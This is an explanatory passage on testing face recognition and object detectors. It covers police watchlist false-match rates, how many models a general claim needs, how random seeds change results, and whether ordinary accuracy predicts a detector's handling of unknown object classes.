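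An update can change accuracy greatly. Earlier versions of NEC's software found about 72% of people on the watchlist, with an FPIR of about 0.1% for lists of 2,000 to 4,000 faces. Version 4 found 89%, with an estimated FPIR of 0.017% for a list of 10,000. Its false positive rate per enrolled face was roughly 15 to 30 times lower, although the two tests used different people and deployments.

Grother illustrates the same progress with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from Idemia and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision both gave a strong match, but two algorithms from 2014, one of them NEC's, failed to match the photographs. He lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk.

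Settings other than the threshold can also affect demographic results. When Mansfield let NEC's software accept less clear and less frontal faces in the London video, the overall TPIR at a threshold of 0.60 rose from 85% to 89%. The software had falsely matched two Asian and four Black subjects before the change, and it falsely matched four Asian and three Black subjects after it. These numbers are too small to establish a demographic effect, but they show that the group with the most false matches can change even when the software version and threshold stay the same.

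NIST advises operators to know their algorithm, test the system they run, and set the threshold for the group with the highest FPIR. With Corsight and a watchlist of 18,000, a threshold of 50 gives an overall FPIR of about 1 in 1,900, which meets the police guideline of 1 in 1,000. The rate for Black women does not meet the guideline until the threshold rises to 55, where it is about 1 in 1,200. Raising the threshold from 50 to 55 lowers the overall TPIR from 91.7% to 89.3%.

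## How many models does a general conclusion need?

Studies of detectors typically test three to eight models, but their readers usually want to know about detectors in general. One way to judge how far the results extend is to treat the tested models as a sample of all detectors of that kind.

Suppose a quarter of all face detectors miss women more often than men, and the rest miss men more often. If a researcher picks three detectors at random, there is a 42% chance (0.75³) that all three miss men more often, even though a quarter of detectors do the opposite. Another researcher testing three others could easily find a mixed result, and published results for men and women do conflict.

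The same reasoning limits how common exceptions could be when a study finds none. If *n* randomly chosen systems include no exception, the 95% upper bound on the share of exceptions among all systems is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). If exceptions were more common than that, a sample of *n* systems would include none less than 5% of the time. The bound is 63% for three systems, 53% for four, 39% for six, 31% for eight and 10% for thirty. Getting it below 5% takes 59 systems.

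Even a claim that most systems show a pattern needs at least five randomly chosen systems that all show it, because with only four, exceptions could still be a slight majority. All six face detectors that Dooley and colleagues tested on degraded images did worse on darker skin, but up to 39% of face detectors could still be exceptions. One exception among the six would have raised that limit to 58%. The four products in the British police tests are one too few to support a claim about most products by themselves, although NIST's much larger survey found a similar pattern in false matches.

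Real studies support weaker conclusions than these figures suggest, because researchers don't draw models at random. They choose ones that are popular, free to download or easy to run. Many of these share training images or a backbone, the pretrained network that extracts features from the image. Suppose that three detectors share a backbone and therefore always behave alike. In one case out of four, all three will show the minority pattern, compared with one case out of 64 if they were independent. The three detectors count as one, for which the upper bound is 95%. The four earlier detectors that Zhang and colleagues compared on COCO-Open all use the same transformer and training data, so they may be closer to one independent system than to four.

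A stronger design varies the architecture, the training run and the test images. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) uses this design to measure how much fine-tuning for a narrow task reduces detectors' ability to find objects outside their list of classes. All 60 comparisons on PASCAL VOC and all 36 on OpenImages showed a loss. In a separate check on two tasks, average recall fell by 11.8 and 21.2 points for Faster R-CNN, and by 13.0 and 21.3 points for YOLOX. If the 60 comparisons were of independent systems, the upper bound on the rate of exceptions would be 5%. But they include repeated training runs of the same architectures, so the bound for architectures is looser.

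### One architecture is not one model

Training the same network twice on the same images usually produces two different models, because training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. A number called the seed determines these choices. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but may behave differently elsewhere.

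In one study, researchers trained the image classifier ResNet-50 fifty times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary test did little to predict which runs would do best on the pixelated images. If the results follow a normal distribution, two runs differ by an average of 2.7 points on those images. The seeds alone could therefore explain a 3-point difference on such images between two architectures trained once each.

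The spread depends on how the images change. It was only 0.3 points when D'Amour and colleagues altered the brightness. More training data did not eliminate the spread. A larger network, pretrained on about 300 million images, was far more accurate on pixelated images and varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when the contrast was altered, its standard deviation was 1.9 points, more than twice that of ResNet-50.

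Detectors can vary in the same way. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Grounding DINO on forest images three times with different seeds, always using the word "person" for people. When the test prompt also used "person", average precision was 64.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. With "victim" instead, it fell to 54.4% and the standard deviation rose to 5.2 points. With "body", the figures were 42.1% and 7.6 points. Three runs can't give a precise standard deviation, but the difference between 0.2 and 7.6 is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The three models would have looked interchangeable if they had been tested only with "person".

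Demographic gaps also change from run to run. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small network 50 times to predict people's income from census records. The gap in error rates between men and women varied widely, while the overall F1 score barely changed. Almost all of this variation came from the order of the training examples. When they fixed the order and changed only the starting weights, the gaps in different runs rose and fell together during training, with an average correlation of about 0.94.

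Ganesh and colleagues' explanation is that a network's predictions are less certain for under-represented groups, so the last few batches of training examples can easily change them. The gap therefore also varies between passes through the training data. They suggest measuring it after each pass in a single run, which takes much less computation than training the model many times. However, their network had one hidden layer of 64 units, so the gap may vary by a quite different amount in a face detector.

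The evidence from larger image models is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a classifier for skin conditions, and the accuracy gaps between skin types were larger in some copies than in others. But accuracy varied between copies by more than chance would easily explain for only one of the four skin types they checked (p = 0.03), and that result would not be significant after correcting for four tests. The researchers call it exploratory.

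The seed and the architecture may affect different measures of performance. In *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a study of image classifiers, changing the seed affected accuracy on Asian faces more than changing the other training settings did, while architecture had the largest effect on robustness to shifted images.

The best way to divide a fixed number of training runs among architectures depends on the question. Suppose that a demographic gap has a standard deviation of 3 points between architectures and 1 point between runs of the same architecture, and that a researcher with ten training runs wants to estimate the average gap across all architectures. Ten runs of one architecture give a standard error of √(3² + 1²/10), or 3.0 points. One run of each of ten architectures gives √((3² + 1²)/10), or 1.0 point. To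 compare two particular architectures instead, the researcher should train each one five times.

### Does ordinary accuracy predict performance on unknown classes?

Testing a few models might be enough if ordinary accuracy reliably predicted how a model handles unknown classes, because researchers could then estimate how other models would do from their published accuracy. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from image classifiers, not detectors.

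Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that on small standard benchmarks, accuracy on known classes correlated strongly (0.95) with AUROC, which measures how well a classifier's confidence separates known from unknown images. They then tested a range of architectures trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large image collection, using 1,000 unknown classes that resembled the known ones and 1,000 that did not. The correlation was 0.88 for the similar classes and 0.63 for the dissimilar ones.

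Within the ResNet family, the correlations between accuracy and open-set performance were 0.99 and 1.00. A researcher who tested only those models would have concluded that accuracy predicts open-set performance almost perfectly. One transformer, ViT, did not follow the general trend, but it had seen some of the "unknown" classes during pretraining.

Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate classifiers tend to be better calibrated, meaning their confidence matches how often they are right, so low confidence is a better sign of an unfamiliar class. This is a reason to expect the correlation but doesn't guarantee it, because training calibrates confidence only on known classes. A classifier can be well calibrated on those classes and still give an elephant a high score for "cow".

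*A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) tested 525 ImageNet classifiers and found a rank correlation of 0.65 between accuracy and AUROC for detecting unknown classes. If both follow a normal distribution, the more accurate of two random classifiers is also better at recognising unknown classes about 73% of the time. Among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers, the correlation was only 0.34 to 0.43, depending on how difficult the unknown classes were, and the more accurate classifier would be better at recognising them about 62 to 65% of the time. Correlations usually shrink when the models are more alike, but the lower figures are still relevant because a buyer is likely to be choosing among these top models.

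The survey also revealed a problem with a benchmark built around a single model. ImageNet-O is a set of images from unknown classes, selected because ResNet-50 had difficulty recognising them as unknown. All the other classifiers did better on it than ResNet-50, and many did well. Galil and colleagues instead ranked the unknown classes by difficulty separately for each classifier, and most classes appeared at every level of difficulty, depending on the classifier. Among the exceptions was the viceroy butterfly. All 525 classifiers labelled more than half of its pictures as monarchs, a known class that looks almost identical.

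The effects of remedies also varied between models. ODIN, a method that adjusts how a classifier computes its confidence, greatly improved the recognition of unknown classes for some classifiers and worsened it for others. Tests on three or four classifiers could have shown either result, depending on which ones were chosen.

### Inverse correlations that a narrow choice of models hides

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where models that did better on ordinary images did worse on shifted ones. Their tests changed the images but kept the same classes, so the results are relevant to problems such as demographic shift rather than to unknown objects.

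The main experiment used Camelyon17, a collection of medical images. The researchers took ten copies of one network, pretrained with different seeds, and retrained the last layer of each using ten seeds and one to ten passes through the data, producing 1,000 models. In nearly every copy, accuracy on shifted images fell as ordinary accuracy rose. The trend became much clearer when they added models trained to rely on different features from one another.

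When Teney and colleagues plotted only the models trained for ten passes and combined all ten copies, the inverse pattern disappeared. These models had almost the same ordinary accuracy but widely varying accuracy on shifted images, as an earlier large study had reported for this dataset. Researchers often test robustness only on the models with the best ordinary accuracy, which can exclude the models that would reveal a trade-off.

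Accuracy on images similar to the training data can trade off against accuracy on other images when a model relies on a clue that is useful in training but misleading elsewhere. For example, if most cows in the training images stand on grass, a classifier that relies on grass will do better on similar images and worse on cows on a beach. Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations between the two kinds of accuracy, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. They also warn that testing several architectures may not be enough, because different architectures can learn the same misleading clues.

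### Do the classifier results apply to detectors?

Results for detectors are mixed. Montoya and colleagues measured AUROC for three detectors trained on PASCAL VOC, using several methods of scoring detections. The table shows results for unknown objects that resemble known ones.

| Detector | mAP on known classes | COCO, highest class probability | COCO, GEN | OpenImages, highest class probability |
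|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 48.7% | 73.8% | 87.4% | 70.5% |
| YOLOv8 | 54.7% | 85.2% | 81.3% | 85.1% |
| RT-DETR | 70.4% | 94.2% | 74.9% | 62.7% |

On COCO, AUROC rises with mAP when the score is the highest class probability and falls when the score is GEN. On OpenImages, the most accurate detector has the lowest AUROC even when the score is the highest class probability. If mAP and AUROC were unrelated, their rankings of three detectors would still have a one in three chance of matching perfectly or being exact opposites, so none of these columns can establish a trend. RT-DETR's pretraining data also included many of COCO's "unknown" classes.

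Other comparisons suggest that good performance on known classes does not guarantee good performance on unknown ones. *Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) found that methods with similarly high average precision on known classes differed greatly on unknown ones. In the later comparison by Tang and colleagues, ORE and Faster R-CNN did about equally well on known animals, but Faster R-CNN scored more than twice as high on unknown ones. *OSAD* (2024), which tested detectors on aircraft in radar images, reports that detectors that did well on unknown types generally did well on known types too, but the reverse did not hold.

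Detectors with similar average precision can also produce very different numbers of false alarms. Kim and colleagues tested four open-vocabulary detectors, which had an average precision of 54 to 58% for people before fine-tuning. They then counted "person" detections in 4,400 forest images that contained no people, though most showed belongings such as jackets or bags. At a threshold of 0.25, with "person" as the only prompt, GLIP produced 89,942 false detections, Grounding DINO 3,977, OmDet-Turbo 3,686 and OWLv2 none.

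The same threshold may not be equally strict for all four detectors, so a fairer comparison would set each threshold so that all four found the same share of real people. But the detectors also made different kinds of errors. About 74% of Grounding DINO's false detections were on belongings, compared with 6% of GLIP's. Most of GLIP's were on background. Adding the belongings' names to the prompt cut Grounding DINO's false detections to 1,467, but GLIP's rose slightly to 91,457. Testing only one of these two detectors would have given the wrong impression of whether adding the names helps the other.

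*COCO-O* (2023) tested more than 100 detectors on images with six kinds of natural shift and found that, among older designs, mAP on shifted images rose with ordinary mAP. But the classes stayed the same, so the survey can't show how accuracy relates to performance on unknown objects. Studies of that question have tested far fewer detectors. Ammar et al. and Miller et al., for instance, each compared seven.

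### What a small study can support

A test of one system can support a conclusion about that system, in the version and with the settings tested, regardless of how many other systems the study includes. The test still needs enough images and people, and the conclusion covers only conditions like those in the test.

One system is also enough to prove that a failure exists. Faster R-CNN labelled an elephant "cow" with a confidence of 0.96, which shows that a high score does not guarantee that the object belongs to a known class. This example does not show how often the error occurs or whether most detectors make it.

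A single counterexample can refute a universal claim. In the kiosk study, a neural network found every face in pictures where an older method often missed people with darker skin, so not all face detectors have a skin-tone gap on those pictures. Likewise, the results with GEN show that a more accurate detector doesn't always have a higher AUROC on unknown objects.

A small study can't establish that one architecture family is better than another. If one transformer beats one two-stage detector, the cause could be the architecture, the pretraining data, the size of the network, the training settings or the seed. To isolate the architecture, researchers would need several models from each family, trained on the same data with several seeds each. A claim about detectors in general would also need models from many developers, including commercial ones.

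Training many models is expensive, which is a fair defense of small studies. Ganesh and colleagues cite a cost of about $450,000 to train one model of GPT-3's quality, so dozens of repeat runs are impractical at that size. Detectors are usually much smaller, and a survey can often avoid training by using existing models, as Galil and colleagues did with publicly available classifiers. But public collections often include only one trained copy of each model, so researchers can learn little from them about variation between random seeds. Surveys of commercial products depend on developers agreeing to take part, and those developers' products may not be typical.

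An audit of one widely used product also matters in itself. If one product carries out 70% of the face searches in a country, its error rates apply to most of the face searches there. The sampling bounds give a product with millions of users the same weight as an abandoned research model. The test of the Police National Database algorithm was important for people in Britain whether or not its results applied to other software.

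Such an audit is just as valid when training runs vary, because the operator uses one trained copy and the audit measures that copy. But because runs vary, a retrained version may have a different demographic gap even if the architecture and training data stay the same, so the operator needs to repeat the test after each update.
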